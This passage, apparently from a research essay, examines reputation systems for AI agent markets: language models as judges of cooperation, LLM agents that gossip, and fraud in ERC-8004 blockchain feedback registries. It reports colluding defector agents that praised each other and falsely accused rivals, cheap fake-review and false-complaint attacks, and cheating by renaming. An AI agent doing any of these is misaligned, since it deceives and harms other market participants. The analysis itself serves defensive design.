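The premise about sanctions is the weakest of the three. Hu and colleagues say that exclusion must hurt, and cite brain studies of social pain. But they also cite the condition q > c/b, which comes from models where agents feel nothing. In the 2024 model by Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, as in much of the field, the share f of a strategy changes at the rate

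f(π − π̄),

where π is what the strategy earns and π̄ is the average. Strategies that earn more than average spread, and the rest decline. The equation contains nothing about what an agent remembers or whether it minds a bad label.

Operators can produce the same effect by choosing between configurations. In the earlier calculation for simple standing, a discriminator earned 3.88 and a lone defector 0.14. An operator that compared these earnings would drop the defecting configuration and copy the other one, even if neither agent had a record of its own past. The operator doesn't need to understand why the agent lost customers, but it must bear the loss and be able to replace the agent.

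However, selection by operators does not solve the identity problem, because if renaming is cheap, the most profitable configuration may be one that cheats and returns under a new name. With a ceiling of 2.5 jobs' profit and a gain of four from each fraud, it comes out 1.5 ahead every time, and operators who care only about earnings will copy it.

Unplanned changes to an agent make its record less useful, but not necessarily useless. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market, quality changes about every ten weeks, and records remain useful if the registry deletes them in time. A deliberate swap is worse because the operator can time it for when the record is most valuable. Hu and colleagues' case is therefore strongest on identity. They acknowledge that an existing reputation system for simulated language model agents works, and attribute its success to persistent identities, stable configurations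 and the absence of attackers. How far an open market can supply those conditions remains in dispute. Giving each operator a single name, testing agents after updates and giving copies a shared label would supply some of them.

### Agents with no accountable operator

These measures depend on an operator that loses something when its agents behave badly. Hu and colleagues describe agents without such an operator, such as agents created by other agents, abandoned agents still running, and agents that control their own digital wallets.

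Selection could still work on some of these agents. An agent that pays for its own computing will eventually shut down if a bad label drives its customers away, and successful agents may have the money to copy themselves. But selection removes a cheat only after it has done harm, and it does not affect an abandoned agent whose bills someone else keeps paying. It also favours agents that rename themselves if renaming is profitable.

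One possible remedy is to require an owner. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run but people would own. The label and legal liability could attach to the corporation. Hu and colleagues consider this a useful complement to their own approach, but note that it makes the owner accountable rather than the agent.

A deposit can deter fraud even if nobody knows who is behind an agent. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline example, a deposit of 59 per cent of the value at stake would remove the immediate gain from fraud, if locking up the money and doing the work well cost nothing. If locking up the money costs 5 per cent of the deposit, the required deposit rises to 62 per cent. Smaller deposits can be enough when the agent has valuable future business to lose. Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit requires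 some authority to decide when a participant forfeits it. If that authority accepts a mistaken complaint, an honest agent loses its deposit as well as its good label.

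## How language models assign and use labels

Deciding when an agent forfeits a deposit requires judging complaints about the agent. A language model can read thousands of complaints cheaply, so a registry may well use one to judge them. The labels would then depend on the norm the model happens to apply, and developers do not design their models to apply any particular norm.

### Twenty-one models as judges

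In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to label people as good or bad. Two were versions of Llama 2 from 2023, fifteen were from 2024, and four (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral Small, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) were from early 2025. Each prompt named a donor and a recipient, and stated whether the model had previously thought the recipient good or bad and whether the donor had helped. The model then had to call the donor "good" or "bad". Combining five wordings, nine contexts, 240 pairs of names and the four combinations of recipient label and donor action gave 43,200 prompts.

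The table shows how often eight of the models gave the donor a good label, in per cent.

| Model | Year | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 96.1 | 0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 84.7 | 0 | 61.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 100 | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 |
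| GPT-4o | 2024 | 100 | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 100 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 100 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 100 | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 |

The models largely judged conduct towards good recipients similarly. Nineteen of the 21 almost always approved of helping them, and all except Llama 2 7B disapproved of at least three quarters of refusals to help them.

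The models disagreed widely about how to treat bad recipients. Most approved of helping them but differed in how often they excused a refusal to help, which puts these models between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In most model families, newer or larger versions excused more refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 31 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 69 per cent. In the Gemma family, however, the rate fell from 50 per cent in the smaller model to under 1 per cent in the larger.

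A typical model is therefore lenient to donors that help bad agents and harsh to donors that refuse them. Both verdicts make sense if the model judges mainly the act, because helping seems kind and refusing seems unkind whoever the recipient is. But together they discourage agents from acting on bad labels. With b = 5 and c = 1, a good label is worth 5, as in the earlier example of agent C. If Claude 3.5 Haiku is the judge, a donor that refuses a bad recipient saves 1 but loses 4.1 on average, because it is 82 percentage points less likely to get a good label. Even with GPT-4o as the judge, it loses 1.6.

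Refusing a bad recipient pays only if it lowers the chance of a good label by less than c/b, here 20 percentage points. Under 17 of the 21 models it lowers the chance by more. Only DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B make it worthwhile both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones. (Under Llama 2 7B, a donor does best by refusing everyone.)

Excusing even a few refusals keeps bad labels from spreading. In the earlier calculation with 1 per cent errors, image scoring left 34 per cent of discriminators with good labels. The share would be 88 per cent with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 97 per cent with GPT-4o, but 23 per cent with Gemma 2 27B and 12 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. The last two models sometimes give a bad label for helping a good recipient and almost never excuse a refusal, so they do not meet the condition r + s > 1.

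### Cooperation under the models' norms

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents that adopt a model's verdicts and tend to copy more successful strategies. With shared labels, 1 per cent errors and a benefit of five times the cost, the average rate of helping depended strongly on the norm:

| Norm | Rate of helping |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
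| Shunning | 24% |

Simple standing falls behind stern judging here because these agents can change strategy, and stern judging protects better against the spread of unconditional helpers.

Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation, as expected from its resemblance to stern judging. GPT-4o did poorly, although its treatment of bad recipients is close to simple standing. It gave good labels to a fifth of the donors that refused good recipients, which weakens the penalty for defection. Grok 2 followed no recognisable norm towards bad recipients but still produced high cooperation.

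Cooperation was higher under Llama 3.3 70B than under Claude 3.5 Haiku when agents shared labels, but lower when they kept private ones. With private labels, cooperation under Llama fell almost to zero, because under stern judging, agents who disagree about a recipient also come to disagree about the donor. The recipient's label has little effect on Haiku's judgments, and cooperation under Haiku stayed moderate with both shared and private labels. An operator therefore needs to know whether purchasers will share labels before choosing a model to assign them.

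The simulations gave all agents the same judge, but buyers in a real market would probably use different models. On the same set of prompts, GPT-4o excused 68.5 per cent of refusals towards bad recipients and Claude 3.5 Haiku excused 13.5 per cent, so the two must have disagreed in at least 55 per cent of these cases. Both had the same facts, so better evidence about what happened would not settle such disagreements.

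*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) suggests, using a mathematical model, one way to reduce disagreement when labels are private. In the model, simulated people interact with each other and with an artificial agent that follows a fixed strategy, and they judge the agent only by its acts. Under most norms, cooperation increases even if only a small share of interactions involve the agent.

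An artificial agent that always helps can reduce disagreement about reputations. Nearly everyone regards it as good, so they also agree about anyone who helps or refuses it. If one act in ten were directed at such an agent, disagreement in the earlier equation for stern judging with 1 per cent assessment errors would settle at about 16 per cent instead of 50.

### Names, context and instructions

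Pires and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so the variation in verdicts came mainly from the prompts. Context had the largest effect. The models were almost 40 per cent less likely to excuse a refusal to help a bad recipient when the prompt described a concrete need and stated the costs and benefits than when the prompt was vague.

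Changing the gender or apparent region of the names altered the results by up to almost 10 per cent. On average, the models were more lenient towards women who refused men than towards men who refused women.

Some models were much more sensitive to such details than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged consistently, while Grok 2's verdicts varied a good deal with names, wording and context. These errors, like the unreadable receipts described earlier, do not average out for the agents they affect. Grok 2 excused about half of all refusals towards bad recipients, but a judge like it might excuse most of them in one line of business and few in another. An agent working in the less favoured line would then usually get a bad label for refusing bad customers. The results may also apply poorly to markets, because the prompts described personal requests, such as someone needing money to eat. A model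 may judge a purchaser that turns down a supplier quite differently.

Some models did not always give a verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often replied that it had too little information, especially when the donor had refused or the context was vague. The researchers excluded these replies, so the model's figures in the table cover only the cases it judged. A registry should probably allow such replies. It could then keep the old label, which Kim and Murase's results favour, and ask for more evidence.

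The researchers also tried to steer four of the models by telling them that the goal was to maximise cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Pro then approved of helping bad recipients in 87 per cent of cases instead of 62, and excused refusing them in 44 per cent instead of 70. This moved it towards image scoring. By the earlier calculation, a donor would now do better to help bad recipients, whereas under the original prompt it did better to refuse them.

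The effects of other instructions varied by model. When asked what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged the same way, Llama 3.1 8B almost stopped giving good labels, and its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85 to 2 per cent. Asking Phi-4 to imagine itself in the donor's position raised the share of refusals it excused from 53 to 84 per cent. Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements hardly changed under any of the instructions.

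An operator could avoid much of this by asking the model only what happened. Ordinary software could then look up the recipient's label and apply the chosen assessment rule. The model might still misread a report, but it would no longer choose the rule.

### Judging members of a group

Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are newer than any of the 21 models, though both now have successors. They used the three-player game in which each member can contribute to a common pool. Each model judged all twelve combinations of a member's act, that member's label and the labels of the other two, 50 times each under each type of prompt.

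Given only a description of the game, both models behaved much like image scorers, tending to approve of contributing and disapprove of refusing almost regardless of the labels. The researchers called the two acts X and Y to avoid loaded words, but the prompt described X as shouldering "a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome", which may have encouraged the models to approve of it.

Two longer prompts gave the models more guidance. One summarised what the leading eight norms have in common. The other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that refusing could sometimes be acceptable. With either prompt, the models approved of refusals more often, mainly when both of the other members were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of a good member's refusal in less than half of cases.

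All 128 successful norms for groups of three require approval in that case, because free riding is profitable unless the other members also refuse to contribute. Suppose each member can contribute 1, and the pool is doubled and shared equally. If all three contribute, each earns a net 1. If only one refuses, the free rider earns 1.33 and the others earn 0.33 each. If the other two also refuse, the free rider earns nothing.

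The models' reluctance is understandable, since refusing also hurts the other good member. The summary of the leading eight doesn't settle the matter, because those norms apply to pairs. An operator that wants this rule for groups would need to state it and check that the model follows it.

### Agents that act on labels

A label affects cooperation only if other agents act on it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with language model agents that played the donation game with changing partners. They prompted each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. In half of the conditions, recipients also posted public messages about donors, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

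| Model | Year | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 2024 | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2025 | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 2025 | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every case, although the size of the effect is uncertain for some models. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the standard error for Qwen3 with gossip is 24 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues point out that an earlier reputation system for language model agents, by Ren and colleagues (2025), started with some altruistic agents in the group, whereas the agents in the Zhu study cooperated without any.

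Replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the prompt explained what the digits meant. Even with the explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. A registry that publishes only a good or bad label may therefore encourage less cooperation than one that publishes written reports.

In another test, the researchers added an agent that never helped and never posted messages. The others helped it less and less as they learned how it behaved. The researchers also added a pair of defectors that praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the pair, partly because the regular agents compared public messages with their own experience.

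Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, studied how five small models treat strangers with a public score between −5 and 5. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, all from 2025. Each trial was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The three models trained to reason step by step cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. The gap was 37 points for the other two models.

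The models responded much less to the prospect of having their own record. Telling them their choice would be public raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 among the others. This is not surprising in a single round, where a good score brings no later reward.

### Agents that learn from their rewards

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reputation, so their behaviour in these games may partly reflect that text. Simpler learning programs learn only from their payoffs. Geng and colleagues show that such agents can sustain cooperation under all of the leading eight norms if they always have access to each other's labels and γ exceeds c/b. In their simulations, agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate under each norm.

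Learning is difficult because an agent that helps loses something immediately, while the benefit comes later and through other agents. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a single learner among agents that follow fixed rules. The learner observes how the others act and what they report, builds a model of each, and uses these models to calculate how a small change in its own conduct would affect its later income.

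In the main test, one of the other two agents never helped, and the second was more willing to help when it and its partner both had good reputations. The learner reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Four existing learning methods failed to adapt their behaviour to reputations, and the two shown in detail almost stopped helping.

The learner also chose what to report about the others. When each pair could meet only once in each role, its payoff fell to 79 per cent of the reference and it began giving the same report whatever the donor had done. Informative reports had benefited the learner mainly through later dealings with the same agents. A registry for strangers may therefore need to give agents another reason to report accurately.

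In a version with the prisoner's dilemma, the learner faced two agents that used stern judging and learned to profit by cheating partners in good standing. Tests against agents that always help or always defect would not reveal this weakness.

In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), learning agents share opinions over a distance that the experimenter can adjust. Sharing encouraged cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and in a game where agents gather apples that grow back only if enough are left. But each agent was also rewarded directly for having a good reputation. A commercial agent would have that incentive only if reputation affected its earnings or its operator added a similar reward.

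### Whether a bad label can be lifted

The models tested as judges would generally allow an agent to recover from a bad label. Pires and colleagues did not mention the donor's previous label in their prompts, so the models would judge a donor with a bad label like any other. Under nearly all of the models, that donor could regain a good label by helping one recipient with a good label. Wei and colleagues stated the acting member's label, but under the basic prompt GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still tended to approve of contributions by members with bad labels. This leniency would help a group escape a state where everyone has a bad label.

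There is much less evidence that language model agents would start helping a reformed agent again. The trials by Jung and colleagues lasted one round, so no agent could recover its reputation. Judging by the scores, each agent was the donor only four times in the main donation game of Zhu and colleagues. Their hostile agents never reformed, and all messages stayed on the public log. Help remained common in groups where donors occasionally refused, but we can't tell from the averages whether those donors later received help.

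The clearest recovery is in the simulations by Geng and colleagues, where whole populations of simple learners moved from defection to cooperation. In Wu and Silva's system, reputation is the average of a fixed number of recent entries, so old misconduct stops counting once enough new entries replace it. But an agent that gets no new entries keeps its old reputation, as with Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor.

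Researchers could test recovery from a bad label by having one agent refuse to help for several rounds and then help reliably. They could count the rounds before others helped it again to measure how long the label lasts in practice.

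## False reports and corrections in working registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared records that nobody can erase. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. One of its registries holds agents' identities and another holds feedback about them.

### One complaint from filing to correction

Suppose the customer that looked in the wrong folder files its complaint about the address-checking supplier under ERC-8004. Anyone with an account on the blockchain can file one, except the supplier's registered owner or an operator the owner has authorised. The customer pays a small transaction fee but needs no deposit and no proof that it ever dealt with the supplier.

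Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registries, describes what a report contains in its guide *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026). The customer submits a number and can add one or two tags, such as "quality" or "speed". It can also link to a longer file and include a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to that file. The registry takes the customer's address from the transaction, so nobody can file in its name without its private key. The file is stored outside the blockchain, and if the customer put it on an ordinary web server, it may have disappeared by the time the supplier wants to contest the report.

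When the customer finds the missing addresses, it can revoke the complaint. Only the account that filed a report can revoke it, so a customer that has lost its key cannot correct its own mistake. Revoking a report marks it but does not delete it. The registry's built-in average then leaves it out, while Quicknode's site still shows it as revoked.

If the customer does nothing, the supplier can attach a reply with a link to its delivery log. Anyone else can also reply, including a service that labels reports as spam. But a reply doesn't change the number in the report, and the supplier cannot appeal to anyone to remove the report. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines three blockchains. It reports that owners had replied to feedback for 8.5 per cent of the agents registered on Base and for practically none on the other two.

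An earlier draft, published by Ethereum, gave suppliers more control over feedback. A supplier that accepted a job was expected to sign an authorisation, and without one the customer could not leave feedback. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion on a forum for Ethereum developers, critics objected that this discouraged feedback without stopping fake reviews, since an operator could authorise its own fake customers. Earlier in the same discussion, a participant who spoke for the designers said that suppliers must not be able to withdraw an authorisation, because they would do so after every bad report. The current version has no authorisation, so suppliers can no longer block feedback from their customers, but people who were never customers can also leave it.

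### How one log can produce different labels

ERC-8004 leaves it to others to turn reports into a label. The registry can calculate an average, but whoever requests one must specify which reviewers to include. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* tells each marketplace, insurer or other user of the data to build its own rules for filtering and weighting feedback.

Suppose the supplier has 20 good reports and the one false complaint, and scorers use the earlier formula, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A scorer that leaves out the revoked complaint gives the supplier 0.95. One that copied the complaint before the customer revoked it, and never checked again, gives 0.91. Quicknode leaves revoked reports out of its feedback score but counts them against the agent in a separate reliability score, so the false complaint would still lower the supplier's reliability score after the customer revoked it. A rival might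 exploit this rule by filing reports about the supplier and then revoking them, although Quicknode also considers how much history each account has.

A label can therefore change even if the log of reports cannot be altered. The label is calculated from the log, and the calculation can ignore revoked or refuted reports and use a forgetting factor to give old ones less weight. The log also preserves corrections, so a supplier can always prove that its customer withdrew the complaint, but the supplier may have to persuade each scorer separately to take the correction into account.

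Scorers can also make labels more permanent than the log requires. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an add-on that links one agent's identities on several blockchains. If an agent is penalized under one identity and then unlinks that identity, the penalty stays with the agent, whereas good reports count only while the link exists. This makes whitewashing harder, but a mistaken penalty would also follow an honest agent.

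### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and feedback report on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. The table shows its main results. The last row follows from the study's figures for agents that lose all their feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
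| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid registration that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reports without a payment proof or task reference | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of filing a report | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with feedback left after removal of flagged reports | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

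Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent do not link to a file that describes the agent. The share of working agents may be lower than the table suggests, because listing a service does not prove that it works.

Reports without evidence may still be true, since some may come from users of free services or from automated checks of whether an agent responds. But on Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind agents there normally use, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the reports. Those payments could have gone to anyone, so the share of reviewers who had paid the agent they rated must be smaller.

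To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced where each account got its first money and flagged accounts with a common source. This method could wrongly link unrelated customers of the same exchange, but the largest groups do not behave like ordinary customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked accounts wrote 21,863 reports about 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback there. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of these accounts then stopped making transactions.

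Without the flagged reports, only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents have any feedback. A purchaser that relied on the remaining reports would have no feedback on most rated agents.

Scores are also easy to manipulate because the registry accepts almost any number. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9, and a single report of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting reports to 0–100 would prevent this attack, but one report of 100 would still lift the median agent's average to 90. Using the median report instead of the average would mainly help agents with long records. Rated agents have two to seven reports on average, depending on the blockchain, so an attacker could control the median with a similar number of fake reports.

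Even honest reports can be hard to combine. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others used it for scores out of 100, so an agent with a perfect 5 could look worse than one with a 60. On Base, hundreds of reports gave an agent's revenue instead of a rating.

The sums at stake are still small. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70. This is 259 times the cost of a report, but it gives a serious fraudster little reason to attack. The data show how cheaply someone can manipulate these scores, but not how much customers have lost as a result.

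### False praise and false accusation

On Ethereum, most of the distortion was false praise. Removing flagged reports lowered affected agents' scores by a median of 11 points, and by 16 among agents that listed a service. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised scores by 9 points, but the flagged reviewers there were not necessarily making false accusations. The largest group mostly gave scores of 70, which would pull down any agent that others rated at 90. These changes cover only agents that had both flagged and unflagged reports, about 160 on each blockchain.

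A few false complaints can have as much effect as many fake good reports. If buyers require a score of at least 0.9, one bad report cancels out nine good ones. Two false complaints would lower the supplier with 20 good reports from 0.95 to 0.88, and it would need six more good reports to get back to 0.9. A cheat with seven good reports and three bad ones would need 28 fake good reports to reach 0.9. At the median fee on Base, the two complaints would cost about half a cent and the 28 good reports about eight cents.

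False praise is more likely than a false accusation to correct itself. It brings a cheat new customers, who lose money but whose complaints eventually expose the cheat. A false accusation drives away the customers whose good reports would have cleared the supplier. As the models of group games showed, a large excess of false bad labels can even trap a whole market in a state where nearly everyone has a bad label.

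Rights to revoke and reply help mainly with false accusations, because an accused supplier has a reason to contest a false report, while an agent that benefits from false praise will keep quiet. Scorers therefore have to look for false praise themselves.

Clark and colleagues noted that counting only bad acts prevents fake praise from repairing a record. But if anyone can file a complaint, a rival on Base could spend less than two cents to get an honest supplier permanently excluded under a five-strike rule. A registry that counts strikes must therefore accept reports only from real customers.

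### Retaliation and withdrawal on eBay

Real customers may still keep quiet if they fear retaliation. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other openly. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and give the buyer a bad rating in return for a bad one. Buyers who expected this had a reason not to complain, which made sellers' records look better than their conduct. The economists Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels examined this problem in *Engineering Trust* (2013), using eBay data and laboratory experiments.

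eBay also let the two sides withdraw their ratings by mutual consent. This was useful when they had settled a dispute or discovered a mistake. But it also gave sellers another reason to retaliate, because a seller that had given a bad rating could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. An honest complaint could then disappear as easily as a false one.

In 2007, eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could give, and a year later it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tested two ways to limit retaliatory ratings in the laboratory. One hid both ratings until neither side could respond to the other's, and the second added a one-sided rating of the seller. Both made feedback more informative and improved trade compared with open two-sided ratings. But with one-sided feedback, sellers can no longer warn each other about buyers who don't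 pay or who threaten a bad rating to get a refund.

Under ERC-8004, a customer can revoke a complaint without the supplier's consent, but the supplier can still bargain for the revocation. Reports are public immediately and show the reviewer's address. If the customer is also a registered agent, the supplier can file a bad report against it, which costs a few cents at most, and offer to revoke that report if the customer revokes the complaint. This may not happen often yet, because *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely rate each other.

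*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes letting reviewers give feedback without revealing their addresses, with a cryptographic check against reusing a credential. A registry could also adopt the hidden ratings from the experiments by storing only a fingerprint of each report until both sides have filed or a deadline has passed. For prepaid jobs, where only the supplier can cheat, feedback from the buyer alone may be enough.

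### Remedies and who can abuse them

All the main remedies for false reports give somebody a new way to cheat.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Who can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of transaction | Reports from people who never paid | Operators that buy from themselves, or real customers that lie |
| Reviewer weighting | Large numbers of reports from new accounts | Trusted reviewers that sell their ratings |
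| Deposit from the complainant | Cheap false complaints | Rivals that can afford more deposits than the supplier |
| Right of reply | Complaints that go unanswered | Cheats that deny everything |
| Independent review | Labels based on one side's account | Reviewers that collude with either side |

Requiring proof of a transaction works better against false accusations than against false praise. Suppose a job costs $20 and the marketplace keeps 5 per cent. A rival that wants to file two false complaints must first buy two jobs for $40, and most of that money goes to the supplier it wants to harm. A cheat that buys 28 jobs from itself spends $560 but loses only the $28 in fees. Each false complaint therefore costs 20 times as much as each false endorsement. CryptoSlate adds that if purchasers treat proof of payment as proof of credibility, big spenders will look trustworthy.

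The registry would also have to check the proof of payment. ERC-8004 lets reviewers declare a payment but doesn't verify it. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the 770 reports with a declared payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reports without any evidence. The researchers could match 669 of the 770 to real payments. But nearly all the payments went into one account that holds money for many agents, so the payments alone did not show which agent the customer had hired. The researchers recommend that the registry accept only payments that reached the rated agent before the report.

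Reviewer weighting sets each review's influence according to the reviewer's record or connections. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends limiting the influence of each reviewer and each funding source, after finding that one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. *AgentValve* (2026) limits influence through a network of trust between agents, so a group of fake accounts has only as much influence as honest agents outside the group give it, however many accounts it contains. An attacker then has to win over or bribe a few trusted reviewers, but a newcomer's honest complaint counts for little. Scorers should also discard suspicious praise without penalising the agent that received it, because otherwise a rival could harm a supplier by buying it obviously fake reviews.

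A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion proposes a deposit for serious complaints:

1. The complainant posts a small deposit, and the complaint remains pending for a short time.
2. The accused agent can challenge it by posting a deposit of its own.
3. Without a challenge, the complaint takes effect and the complainant gets its deposit back.
4. If there is a challenge, an outside arbitrator decides, and the winner takes both deposits.

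Suppose each deposit is $10 and the arbitrator is right 90 per cent of the time. A rival that files a false complaint then loses $8 on average if the accused agent challenges it, so the rival would file only if success were worth more than $80. But if the accused agent misses the deadline for a challenge, the rival gets its money back and the false complaint stands. The accused agent also needs $200 to challenge 20 complaints at once. Two replies in the discussion argue that such mechanisms belong in separate modules, because different markets will need different rules.

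Another developer describes a system with a challenge period of 24 hours, or up to 48 when the network is busy, before results enter the registries. A longer period gives an honest supplier more time to find its delivery log, but it also lets a fraudulent one keep taking orders for longer.

A right of reply is easy to provide, but it helps honest suppliers only if purchasers' software takes replies into account. If the software gives less weight to every disputed complaint, however, cheats will dispute them all. A reply should therefore count only if it contains evidence that someone can check, such as a delivery log with the customer's acknowledgement.

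In AgentReputation, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li propose recording how each job was verified and how strong that method is. Each entry would also have a field for later disputes, reversals and penalties, so a registry could correct a finding without deleting it. Agents would have separate records for different kinds of work.

AgentReputation gives the example of choosing between two agents for a security audit of software that controls $10 million. The first agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security jobs. The second has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security jobs, the latter with an 85 per cent success rate under expert review. A single score would favour the first agent. AgentReputation ignores the debugging jobs and gives more weight to expert review, so it ranks the second agent higher.

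Nobody has yet tested the proposal in a market, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to measure the strength of a verification method. They also warn that agents and reviewers could collude to approve bad work, and suggest choosing reviewers at random and using more than one for important jobs. If one reviewer in ten is corrupt, requiring two independent approvals instead of one cuts a cheat's chance of getting only corrupt reviewers from 10 to 1 per cent. Requiring two approvals also rejects more good work, as does the strict rule that requires two good acts out of two.

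ERC-8004 includes a third registry for independent checks, but the researchers found no working version on any of the three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Expert review would also cost too much for most small jobs, so a registry could reserve it for complaints that the supplier disputes with evidence. In the missing-file case, the reviewer would only have to read a delivery log, not recheck 2,000 addresses.
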